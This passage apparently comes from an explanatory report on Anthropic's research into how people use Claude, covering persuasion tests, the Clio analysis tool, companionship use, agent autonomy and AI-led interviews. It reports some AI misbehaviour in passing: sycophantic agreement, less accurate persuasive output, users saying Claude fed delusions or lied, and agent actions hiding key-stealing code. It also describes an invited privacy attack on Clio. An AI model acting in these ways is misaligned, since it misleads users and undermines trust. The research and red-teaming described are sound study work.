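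The comparison also favors Claude because the human writers were not experts in persuasion. A professional might have beaten both them and the model. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the model and the writers were equally persuasive, since a larger study might have detected a gap.

Anthropic listed further limits. Participants read one argument in isolation, while people usually change their minds through discussion and over time. The study was in English and dealt mainly with American concerns. Some participants may have reported a change because they thought the researchers wanted one. The control does not rule this out, because that pressure is probably weaker when the claim is a plain fact. The researchers did not check whether anyone acted differently afterwards. They had tried using models instead of participants to judge how persuasive each argument was, which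 would have made the test much cheaper to repeat, but the models' scores did not match people's well.

The trend across versions is also hard to interpret. Anthropic said models become more persuasive as they get "larger and more capable", but newer models usually differ from older ones in training as well as size. Later research suggests that size matters less than it seemed to. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which 25,982 US adults gave their views on ten policy issues. Larger models were more persuasive, but each increase in size added less than the one before, and the researchers expected the persuasiveness of single messages to reach a limit soon.

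That ceiling applies to making models bigger, but there are other ways to make them more persuasive. In later experiments, further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and better prompts by as much as 27%, while model size and tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The same methods made the models' statements less accurate, which fits the team's result with the prompt that let the model make things up. *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders* found that Claude was better than paid human persuaders at swaying people who were taking a quiz, so the near-tie of April 2024 is out of date.

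### What the tests could not cover

Even a flawless experiment of this kind could not have shown the team how the public would use Claude. Anthropic had given selected researchers access to Claude from 2022, before its public release, but the way safety researchers use a model is a poor guide to how other people will use it. After the release, thousands and then millions of people used Claude in ways that, as Field put it, the team had "no way to gauge".

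The harm from a flaw depends on how bad the answers are and how often people ask the question. Suppose a test shows that Claude gives bad advice on some subject one time in a hundred. If users raise that subject a million times a month, Claude gives bad advice about 10,000 times a month. The team could estimate the error rate, but it did not know how often users raised the subject.

Until it built Clio, the team had no systematic way to learn what people asked Claude, and so no good way to decide which tests were worth running. It had measured Claude's persuasiveness on the ethics of space exploration without knowing whether anyone asked Claude about that, or how many people were asking how to vote. It had also tested for discrimination in high-risk decisions that Anthropic did not permit customers to automate with Claude, but could not tell whether customers were automating them anyway.

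## How did the team begin to study real conversations?

Anthropic had records of what people asked Claude, but the team could not simply read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, gave four reasons why AI companies had published so little about how people use their products:

- Users tell chatbots private things about themselves and their businesses.
- Reading other people's conversations is repetitive work, and some of them are distressing.
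- Competitors could learn about a company's customers from whatever it published.
- People send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read.

Public collections of conversations didn't look much like the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, so they were a poor substitute for it. People using WildChat, which offered free access to OpenAI's models, often wanted prompts for an image generator. Many users in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection, were testing what the models could and would do.

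Ganguli told Field that a company could get a great deal of insight by giving up privacy, or "a ton of privacy with zero insight". The team wanted something in between, like Google Trends, which shows what large numbers of people search for without revealing any one person's searches. It built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which has Claude, rather than a person, read the conversations.

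Tamkin proposed the idea and built a first version with Ganguli. McCain then built the system that could handle millions of conversations and ran most of the experiments. Handa studied what people used Claude for, Durmus designed the first tests in other languages, and Ankur Rathi worked on privacy. The paper has 21 authors, including Anthropic co-founders Clark and Jared Kaplan.

McCain also led talks with civil society organisations while the team was developing Clio. The team consulted experts in privacy, safety and civil liberties, and in response tested the tool in more languages and explained its privacy protections more clearly. The talks covered government access to data, which was a reasonable worry because a tool that sorts millions of private conversations by subject could be useful for surveillance.

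### From one conversation to a category

Suppose that Anna Keller, an invented nurse at St Brigid's clinic in the village of Harrow Green, asks Claude whether to resign and open a bakery with her savings of £30,000. Her conversation then turns up in a random sample that the team wants to analyse. (For the main analysis in the 2024 paper, the team sampled a million conversations from one week in October.)

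Clio first records several attributes of each conversation, which the team calls facets. A simple program can count the messages, and Claude works out the other facets by answering questions such as what language the user wrote in or what they wanted. The team prompts Claude to answer in no more than two sentences and to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. For Keller's conversation, Claude might write that the user wanted advice on leaving a nursing job to open a bakery, omitting her name, clinic and village.

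This first privacy check is imperfect. In one of the paper's real examples, from WildChat, a user asked about tactics in the video game Jailbreak, and Claude kept the game's name in its summary. The name did not appear in the title of the group Clio assigned the conversation to.

Next, Clio groups similar summaries. A small language model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, known as an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each summary can then be treated as a point in space. An algorithm called k-means places a chosen number of centres, *k*, among the points and assigns every point to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until little changes. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

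Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

Here *x* is the position of a summary, *c(x)* is the centre of its group, and the sum runs over all the summaries. Keller's conversation would probably end up near those of teachers who want to open cafés.

The team often uses thousands of groups. Anthropic keeps its exact values of *k* secret because they could help people who run many accounts work out how much coordinated abuse would escape notice.

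Clio then discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. In a footnote to a September 2025 report, Anthropic gave the minimum for groups of user requests as 500 conversations from 250 accounts. A group of only nurses who wanted to open bakeries would almost certainly be too small, so Keller's conversation would count only as part of a broader group.

A more capable version of Claude names each group after reading 50 summaries from it and 50 similar ones from outside it. It writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words that distinguishes the group from its neighbours, again leaving out private information. Keller's group might be titled "Advise on leaving a job to start a small business".

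Thousands of titles are still too many to browse, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It takes about 40 related groups at a time, proposes broader categories for them, merges duplicates and assigns each group to the category that fits best. It then renames each category to match what is in it, and repeats the process for the next level up. The number of categories shrinks by about the same ratio at each level:

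ratio = (top categories ÷ base groups)^(1/(levels − 1))

With 1,000 base groups, ten top categories and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has 100 categories. Keller's group might be under "Give career advice", which might be under "Help with work and business".

As a last check, Claude rates each group's description for privacy from 1 to 5. A 1 means the description could identify an individual, a 3 means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, and a 5 means it contains nothing identifying. Clio removes any group whose description contains private information. The researcher then sees a map or tree of the remaining groups, with their sizes, and can colour it by attributes such as language. The team estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

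These protections apply to research. When Anthropic's enforcement staff use Clio to look for misuse, the company turns off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To check whether Claude summarised conversations correctly, staff read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Half of the conversations were chosen at random, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged the other half as potentially harmful. Claude's inaccurate summaries usually left out some of the subjects covered in a long conversation. Staff also checked 5,904 placements of conversations in 183 groups and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

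The team then tested the whole process on conversations whose subjects it already knew. Claude wrote 19,476 of them, on 20 broad subjects and in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing, and scored above 92% in every language. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it scored 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attributed part of this drop to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the invented conversations less realistic.

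Both scores probably overstate Clio's performance a little. The team gave it the list of correct subjects, so it only had to match its groups to them. When Clio created its own categories, it filed many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Claude had also written each conversation to fit a single subject, but Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of real Claude.ai conversations cover several.

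In the privacy test, a language model audited each stage for private information. It found some in about 10% of the original conversations, in 1.5% of the summaries and in none of the final group descriptions. (The sample was 5,000 conversations according to the paper's text, but 25,000 according to its table of experiments.) The model had been correct on 98% of 1,237 test examples, some of which contained made-up private details.

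The result is encouraging, but one language model was checking the work of another, so the test will miss a detail if both models overlook it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that failures at different stages might be connected. They also could not offer a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy, for example, provably limits how much one person's data can affect a published result, but it is hard to apply to descriptions in free text.

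Clio therefore depends on a combination of imperfect protections. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from output like Clio's, lists them as removing personal details, grouping, filtering and auditing by a language model.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an attack that the company invited. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credit and the groups it was about to publish from three outside studies. The researchers could not identify any users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because Claude had carried distinctive phrases over into the group's description. In response, Anthropic planned much higher minimum group sizes. Its staff had reviewed every group by hand before the attack and altered or removed a few per cent, so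 the result applies to Clio combined with human review, not to Clio alone.

### Support, advice and companionship

The first large analysis gave the team an overview of what people did with Claude. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the public announcement of the tool, reported that more than 10% of conversations were about developing web and mobile applications. Education made up more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. The team also compared languages and found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than average to be about care for elderly people.

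In 2025 the team used Clio to find and study conversations in which people talk to Claude because of an emotional or psychological need. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) called these affective conversations. They included relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. Public debate about people who form attachments to chatbots had relied heavily on individual stories, which cannot show how common such attachments are.

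The team started with 4,459,238 randomly selected conversations from free and Pro accounts between 6 and 18 April 2025. Claude removed those in which the user mainly wanted a piece of writing, such as a story or a cover letter, and sorted the rest into types. The team kept roleplay conversations only if the user had sent at least four messages. That left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the sample. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%.

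People asked about career changes, relationships, loneliness and the meaning of existence. Some conversations that began as coaching or counselling turned into companionship. Claude resisted what the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, often for safety reasons, such as when someone wanted dangerous weight-loss advice. Meeting so little resistance may make it easier for people to discuss subjects they find shameful, but it may also get them used to more agreement than friends and family usually offer.

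The 2.9% figure depends on how accurately Claude sorted the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that three people labelled 100 conversations that users had chosen to share, and agreed with Claude on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. Because affective conversations are so rare, even a small error can matter. If Claude had wrongly labelled 1% of the other conversations as affective, those mistakes would make up about 43,000 of the conversations it counted as affective, or a third. Still, even if the true figure were twice as high, affective conversations would be a small share of use. Research on ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also found low rates.

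A small share of conversations can also involve many people. The team found that users averaged at most 1.15 conversations in any of the main types, so a few heavy users did not produce the result.

To measure changes in mood, the team took supportive conversations with at least six messages from the user, leaving out roleplay. Claude rated the language in the first three and last three messages on a five-point scale, from -1 for very negative to +1 for very positive. On average, people ended slightly more positively than they began. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were uncommon.

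Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude does not generally reinforce negative patterns. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people tend to describe a problem first and then discuss it in calmer language, whoever they are talking to. The team acknowledged this possibility. People who felt worse may also have left before their sixth message, in which case the study did not count them.

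The ratings covered people's words, not their feelings, and the team did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so it could not tell whether people felt better the following day or were coming to depend on Claude. It also left delusions and extreme patterns of use, which are among the most worrying possibilities, for separate research. The study is much better evidence of how often people turn to Claude for support than of how that support affects them.

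### From consumer chats to business use

Until September 2025, all of the team's published results from Clio came from consumer accounts. Anthropic had run Clio on some business traffic to look for misuse but kept those results internal. That month, in the third report of its Economic Index, Anthropic applied the same approach to a sample of its API customers. The API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude.

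Businesses used Claude differently from consumers. In 77% of the API conversations, customers had Claude produce work with little human input, compared with about half on Claude.ai. Coding and mathematical tasks were more common in the API sample than in consumer use (44% versus 36%), while education was less common (4% versus 12%). If the team had studied only consumers, it would have underestimated how much work people were handing over to Claude entirely.

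The same report extended the research to geography. In the 2024 paper, Tamkin and colleagues had listed Clio's inability to analyse conversations by location as one of the safeguards against its misuse. Nine months later, Anthropic published figures for countries and US states, using IP addresses to work out where people were. It left out any country, or any combination of country and task, with fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts. Figures this broad are unlikely to expose anyone, but the change shows that the company may remove a protection when it has a good research reason to do so.

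API traffic is also harder to interpret. Someone using Claude.ai normally types their own questions and reads the answers, so the transcript contains most of what happened. A business using Claude through the API may have built it into a larger system, and Anthropic sees only the requests that reach its model.

### How much freedom people give AI agents

The team ran into this problem when it studied agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) combined two sources. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, from Anthropic's public API. These came from thousands of customers, but the team had no reliable way to link them into longer tasks, so it had to study each one separately. The second was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent,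 where the team could follow whole sessions but saw mainly software engineering.

In Claude Code, the team measured how long Claude worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The team was more interested in the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. This rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

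The increase was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. The team concluded that better models could not be the whole explanation, and that people were also learning to trust the agent with longer tasks. It argued that agents could already handle more independence than people gave them, citing METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The team warned that this estimate is not directly comparable to its own figure, because METR estimated how long a task would take a human, while the team measured how long Claude ran. A fast model may finish five hours of human work in much less time.

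People also supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

According to the team, beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting than average from the start.

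Claude also limited its own independence by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these cases, it asked the user to choose between possible approaches. People most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical information, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

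For the API sample, Claude rated the risk and autonomy of each action from 1 to 10, and the team averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Most actions were low-risk, and nearly half were in software engineering. One of the riskiest groups, with an average risk of 6.0, involved hiding code that would steal the keys to other systems. The team suspected many actions like this were security tests, but could not confirm it. It also could not tell whether the financial trades that some agents ordered took place.

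| What the team measured in the API sample | Result |
|---|---|
| Actions by agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions | 80% |
| Actions with a human apparently involved in some way | 73% |
| Human involvement in the simplest tasks | 87% |
| Human involvement in highly complex tasks | 67% |
| Actions that appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% |

Some of these figures are probably too reassuring. When the team checked Claude's judgments, it found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so human involvement is likely less common than reported. The 0.8% rate of irreversible actions also amounts to about 8,000 in this sample alone. On the other hand, a customer may have staff who check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

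Anthropic used the results to argue that governments should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes. It recommended making sure that people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. This argument depends on users stepping in at the right moments, but the data show that experienced users step in, not whether they do so at the right moments. The recommendation also suits a company that sells agents, though that doesn't make it wrong.

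These numbers cover a few months, and the field changes quickly. Anthropic later built on the same measures to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, running up to April 2026. By then, users were averaging 20 hours a week with the tool.

### How the results can mislead

In August 2026, Anthropic announced Clio's new name, Anthropic Insights, and published advice on interpreting the tool's output. The company had originally written the advice, which is frank about what can go wrong, for its outside research partners.

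The wording of researchers' questions matters because Claude will answer even when a conversation contains no evidence either way. In Anthropic's example, researchers ask about every user's attitude to running, and Claude might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because reading is done sitting down. Similarly, if researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault in all of them. Anthropic advises researchers to include an option such as "nothing notable", or to first select the conversations in which a problem occurred.

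The tool also tends to exaggerate harm. It prompts Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly and to prefer categories that do so. This helps find abuse, but a category's title may sound worse than most of the conversations in it. For example, Claude can label ordinary guidance about the law "uncredentialed legal advice", or simple agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy".

Researchers also need to be careful with group sizes, because two runs on the same conversations will produce different groups and may split one topic among several. To find out how common something is, Anthropic recommends having Claude sort conversations into fixed categories and using the open-ended groups only to see what each category contains. The companionship study calculated the 2.9% this way. Researchers also cannot use Clio to show that a behaviour never happens, because the minimum group sizes hide anything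 rare, including a single very dangerous request.

The accuracy scores from 2024 do not resolve these problems because they came from questions about the subject of a conversation, not about how Claude behaved or how the user felt. Later studies covered both, so they needed their own tests, such as the comparison with human labels in the companionship study.

Anthropic acknowledges that mistakes are hard to spot because researchers cannot go back and read the conversations. The team withheld all the answers to one question from the University of Oxford's 2026 study because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Staff noticed that problem, but an error that produces believable categories could easily go unnoticed. Reading more conversations would help to catch such errors but would reduce the privacy that Clio was meant to protect.

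Better wording also would not let the team see what happens after a conversation ends, such as whether Anna Keller opened her bakery or lost her savings. Ganguli told Field in late 2025 that the team was looking for new ways to learn how people were affected once they left the chatbot, including combining usage data with surveys and interviews.

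## Why did the team start interviewing people, and what did they say?

The team turned to interviews because conversation data didn't show what people did with Claude's work after the chat, how they felt about it or what part they expected AI to play in their future (Anthropic, *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, 2025). The team decided to "ask people directly", starting with colleagues.

### Anthropic's own engineers

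In August 2025 the team surveyed 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, then interviewed 53 of them at length. It also used Clio to analyse 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, from February and August. Anthropic published the results on 2 December in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025).

On average, staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. They thought 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Much of this was useful but low-priority work, such as interactive dashboards, documentation and small fixes to messy code. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work.

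These figures are rough. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire, had employees recall what share of their work had involved AI a year earlier and choose from bands 20 percentage points wide, so the 28% is an average of coarse guesses. It began by asking for their names, which the team acknowledged might have made them too kind to Claude. The team also cited research by METR, which found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI helped them on code they knew well. Engineers merged 67% more code changes per day when their organisation adopted Claude Code, a measure that does not depend on anyone's opinion. This supports the claim of higher output, although more changes do not always mean more useful ones.

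The transcripts showed staff giving Claude longer tasks. On average, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a transcript rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of user messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of transcripts in which people built new features rose from 14% to 37%.

In interviews, engineers explained that they gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring, and kept most design decisions for themselves. One compared learning to trust Claude to learning to trust Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes and eventually on the daily commute. The interviews also helped explain why some survey respondents reported spending much more time on tasks when they used Claude. Some were cleaning up code that Claude had written, while others were persisting with problems they would once have abandoned.

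Engineers also described losses that the team could not have found in the transcripts. Several worried that they were losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work, a problem the team called the "paradox of supervision". Some engineers now practised without Claude to keep their skills up. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but admitted that Claude gave them better answers, faster. Another felt they were coming to work each day to put themselves out of a job.

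The employees' doubts are easier to believe than the productivity estimates, because they had little reason to exaggerate their doubts to their employer. But the team interviewed the first 53 people who responded, so it could not tell how common each worry was. Anthropic's engineers are also unusual in having early access to new models and a professional interest in making them work.

### How Anthropic Interviewer works

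A few researchers can manage 53 long interviews but not thousands. Anthropic Interviewer, which the team introduced two days after the engineers' study, has Claude ask the questions. The work has three stages:

1. **Planning.** Researchers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model. It contains the goal of the research, their hypotheses about the people they will interview, and good practice from the company's user research team. Claude drafts the questions and the order in which to ask them, and the researchers edit this plan.
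2. **Interviewing.** Claude talks to each participant in text on Claude.ai for 10 to 15 minutes. It follows the plan but makes up further questions in response to what the person says.
3. **Analysis.** A researcher goes through the transcripts with the tool, which takes the interview plan and produces answers to the research questions, with quotations. A separate AI tool finds recurring themes and counts how many people raised each one.

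Anthropic may already have used the tool in the engineers' study. It wrote in the study that "we" conducted the interviews, but when it announced the tool, it mentioned findings "from Anthropic Interviewer" about software engineering at the company.

Academics were also working on interviews led by a language model. In July 2025, Geiecke and Jaravel described an open-source platform that other researchers could use to run them.

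### The first test, on 1,250 professionals

For the first test, the team recruited through crowdworking platforms, where people take on small online tasks, and accepted only those who had another main job. It recruited 1,000 people from any occupation. The largest groups worked in education (17%), computing and mathematics (16%), and arts and media (14%). The team then added 125 creative professionals, nearly half of them writers, and 125 scientists from more than 50 disciplines, because people in both fields were still arguing about what AI should do there.

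Each group had its own interview plan, and participants also filled in a survey.

- **General workforce:** 86% said that AI saved them time, but 69% mentioned a stigma attached to using it at work. A fact-checker had kept quiet when a colleague professed to hate AI. More people expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future (55%) than said they felt secure (41%).
- **Creatives:** 97% said that AI saved them time, and 68% that it improved their work. All 125 wanted to stay in control of what they made, yet many described moments when AI had taken the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas.
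- **Scientists:** 91% wanted more help from AI, especially with new ideas and experimental design. For now they used it mostly for reading, writing and coding. In 79% of the interviews, the main obstacle was that they could not trust the results.

The team then compared these accounts with data on actual use. The team distinguishes augmentation, in which a person and Claude work on a task together, from automation, in which Claude does the task. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role as augmentation and 35% as automation. In the latest Economic Index data on Claude conversations, augmentation accounted for 47% and automation for 49%, with the rest unclassified.

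People may therefore see themselves as more involved than they are. The team also offered other explanations. The participants were different people from the Claude users in the Index, and they may have used other companies' products for some tasks. They may also have reworked Claude's output after the chat, so what looked like automation in the record was a first draft.

The two sets of figures could also differ because the interview figure counts people and the usage figure counts tasks, even if everyone described their habits accurately. Someone might spend a morning writing a report with Claude and then ask it for three short translations. That person could fairly say that they mostly work alongside AI, although three of their four tasks were automation.

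Almost 98% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, and 97% gave a similar rating to how well it had captured their thoughts. These ratings don't establish that the answers were true or that a human interviewer would have drawn out the same ones. The team also noted that crowdworkers may have more experience of AI than other workers, that most participants were Western, and that a text interview misses tone of voice and facial expression.

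### A week of interviews with Claude users

The team opened the tool to the public on the day it published this test. For one week in December 2025, a pop-up in Claude.ai invited users to talk about their vision for AI. Anyone with a personal account at least two weeks old could take part, and 80,508 people did. The team believes this was the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever. The biggest earlier projects it found were the Shoah Foundation's archive of testimony and the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor", each with about 60,000 participants. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* accepts the claim about size, but cautions that those projects differed greatly in depth and stakes.

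Some participants posted their interviews online. In *what the ai*, one such transcript, Claude introduces itself, jokes that it is "an AI asking about AI", and suggests dictating the answers. *anthropic research subject #80,508*, another participant's post, has the same opening. In slightly shortened form, the fixed questions included these:

- If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?
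- Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?
- Could AI develop in a way that goes against that vision or your values?

Claude then classified the transcripts. It assigned each person one category for their main hope and as many worries as applied, an average of 2.3 per person. The table gives Anthropic's figures for the nine hopes and nine of the most common worries.

| Main hope | Share | Worry | Share |
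|---|---|---|---|
| Better and more meaningful work | 18.8% | Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Help with managing daily life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| More free time | 11.1% | Decline of people's own thinking | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Weak laws and oversight | 14.7% |
| Solving society's problems | 9.4% | Misinformation | 13.6% |
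| Building a business | 8.7% | Surveillance and loss of privacy | 13.1% |
| Learning | 8.4% | Malicious use | 13.0% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Loss of meaning and creativity | 11.7% |

Among the interviewees, 11.7% thought AI was too restricted, while 10.8% thought it too permissive or agreeable. About 11% had no worries, and 6.7% raised the risk that AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival.

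Anthropic mainly concluded that people hope AI will help them live better, not merely work faster. Many first mentioned productivity, but when Claude asked what greater productivity would make possible, they talked about their families, hobbies or rest. A worker in Colombia, for example, valued being more efficient because it had left time to cook with their mother.

A tick-box survey would probably have missed this, but the follow-up question may also have encouraged it. Someone who has just asked for help with email, and is then asked what hope lies behind that wish, is likely to look for a nobler answer than wanting less email.

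The conclusion also depends on how the categories are grouped. Anthropic grouped daily life, free time and financial independence as "making room for life", which comes to about 34%, and put better work and building a business together at about 28%. Financial independence could just as reasonably go with work, since it includes earning an income and building businesses. In that case work would lead 37% to 25%.

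### Hopes and fears in the same person

Claude asked people whether AI had ever taken a step towards their vision, and 81% said yes. The most common benefit was faster work (32%). Some gave more unusual examples. A person in Ukraine who cannot speak had built a text-to-speech program with Claude and used it to talk to friends at close to normal speed. A freelancer in the United States said Claude had helped find the right diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones.

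The team also looked for five pairs of benefits and harms, such as learning from AI and losing the habit of thinking. It had Claude record whether people mentioned each benefit or harm anywhere in the interview, and whether they had experienced it or only expected it. A third of people mentioned learning as a benefit, and 91% of those had experienced it. Only 17% mentioned a decline in thinking, and 46% of those had seen it firsthand.

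Answers varied by occupation. Teachers and academics were two and a half to three times as likely as the average respondent to have seen someone's thinking decline, presumably their students'. Among tradespeople, 45% had learned something with AI's help and only 4% had seen anyone's thinking suffer. The team suggested that AI helps most when people have chosen to learn. Nearly half of lawyers had run into unreliable answers, but lawyers were also the group most likely to say that AI had improved their decisions.

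Benefits and fears often went together. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. A graduate student began telling Claude things they could not tell their partner and felt as if they were having "an emotional affair". The link was weakest between economic gains and the fear of losing work. Among independent workers, such as entrepreneurs and small-business owners, 47% reported a real economic gain, compared with 14% of employees of institutions. The fear of losing work was spread fairly evenly.

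The percentages can depend heavily on the definition. When Claude classified answers to the question about concerns, 27% of people were worried about unreliability, but 37% complained of it somewhere in the interview. Both figures are legitimate, and a reader who sees only one could mistake it for the definitive share.

### Who took part, and in what order they answered

The respondents were all Claude users who saw the invitation and chose to accept it. Anthropic acknowledged that these users had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. The day after publication, it corrected its statement that 67% of "people" view AI positively, specifying instead that 67% of interviewees expressed net positive sentiment.

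The large number of interviews does not help with this problem. If the team had drawn 80,508 people at random from a population, the margin of error on the 67% would be about 0.3 percentage points. But if enthusiasts were more likely to accept the invitation, interviewing another 80,000 volunteers would repeat the same bias.

Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. People in Africa, South America and much of Asia were more positive about AI than people in Europe and the United States, and 18% of respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggested that AI may have affected fewer jobs in poorer countries so far, that people there may see technology as a way to get ahead, and that Claude's users there may be unusually keen early adopters. If the last reason is right, some of the difference reflects who uses Claude rather than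 what people in each country think. The worldwide averages also lean towards richer countries, since nearly half of the interviews came from North America and Western Europe.

Claude also asked about hopes before fears, and framed the fears as threats to the vision the person had just described. This could have made people more positive, and more likely to mention a benefit and its matching harm together. Anthropic replied that question order should have affected all five pairs about equally, but people who mentioned one side were 1.6 to 3.0 times as likely to mention the other, depending on the pair.

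That is a fair argument that question order isn't the whole explanation. But question order could still have moderately strengthened the link between hopes and fears in every pair, alongside real differences between pairs. Talkative people could also have added to the effect, because someone who says more has more chances to mention both sides. The reply is only about the link between hopes and fears, so the overall level of optimism could still be too high.

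### Can an AI interview people about AI?

After the first test, the team itself noted that people who know an AI is interviewing them about AI may be less willing to engage, or may answer differently than they would to a person. In the larger study, the interviewer, Claude, was also a product of the company conducting the study. Some people still criticized Claude, telling it that it had fed their delusions, harmed their friendships or lied, but these examples don't show how many others held back out of politeness.

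In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to text interviews about asking for help with their studies. The interviewer was either a trained person or a small AI model far weaker than Claude. The AI asked more than twice as many questions, and the students it interviewed wrote about 65% more in total. Two coders rated how specific the answers were, without labels showing who had led each interview, and found no clear difference.

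However, the experiment was so small that it could have missed a difference of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students in the AI group skipped questions. The researchers also had to discard the AI's four interviews from the first day, when it repeated itself and in one case produced long irrelevant passages. The human interviewers typed from another room, so they could not use tone or body language, which might have given them an advantage. The experiment is therefore a good comparison for a text tool like Anthropic's, but it does not test the AI against a human interviewer at their best.

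Other research suggests that whether an AI interviewer is suitable depends on the subject. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers that use speech, recommends them where follow-up questions are not crucial and emotion is not central. Anthropic's study relied heavily on follow-up questions, and its most memorable results concern grief, war and loneliness. The review also recommends AI for sensitive subjects such as money or sex, because people may give a human interviewer the answer that sounds respectable.

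The evidence on that last point conflicts. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 399 people in which AI-led interviews did worse than human-led ones on sensitive questions. The report, written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, sets out general standards for using AI in surveys. It puts AI data collection in its high-risk category and considers it most dangerous when the AI can write new questions or change their wording.

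An interviewer who adapts to each person may ask people different things. If Claude asks one person what they would do with more free time and another how AI could make them better at their job, their answers may differ because the questions did. Anthropic limited this risk by asking everyone the same core questions, but the follow-up questions still varied across 70 languages. Rothschild and colleagues recommend that researchers read transcripts from a trial run and keep testing the interviewer on fixed scenarios during the study.

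### Who checks the coding?

Claude conducted the interviews, sorted the answers and picked out quotations. Rothschild and colleagues warn against relying on "LLMs all the way down", where language models produce results and others judge them. Models tend to rate text by other models more highly, for instance, and can be accurate overall while getting rare categories wrong. The report recommends that people also categorize some of the answers, so that researchers can measure how often the human and model categories match.

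Anthropic says people remained involved. A small team of researchers analysed the responses after removing users' identities, and staff checked the quotations by hand for private details before publication. That check protects participants, but it does not test whether Claude chose the right category. The main article gives no rate of agreement between Claude and human coders, and refers readers to an appendix for details of the method.

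In the team's earlier study of companionship, people agreed with Claude's labels 84% of the time. If Claude was about as accurate here, the gap between unreliable answers (27%) and misinformation (14%) is probably real. The difference between personal growth (13.7%) and managing daily life (13.5%) is too small to rank them.

### Is it qualitative research?

Kelley Cotter, Ankolika De and Priya Kumar, who study digital technologies at Penn State, object to the whole approach. In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* (2026), they distinguish qualitative data, which can be any text, from qualitative inquiry, in which a researcher tries to understand what an experience means to someone. They argue that Claude can collect the data but cannot do the inquiry.

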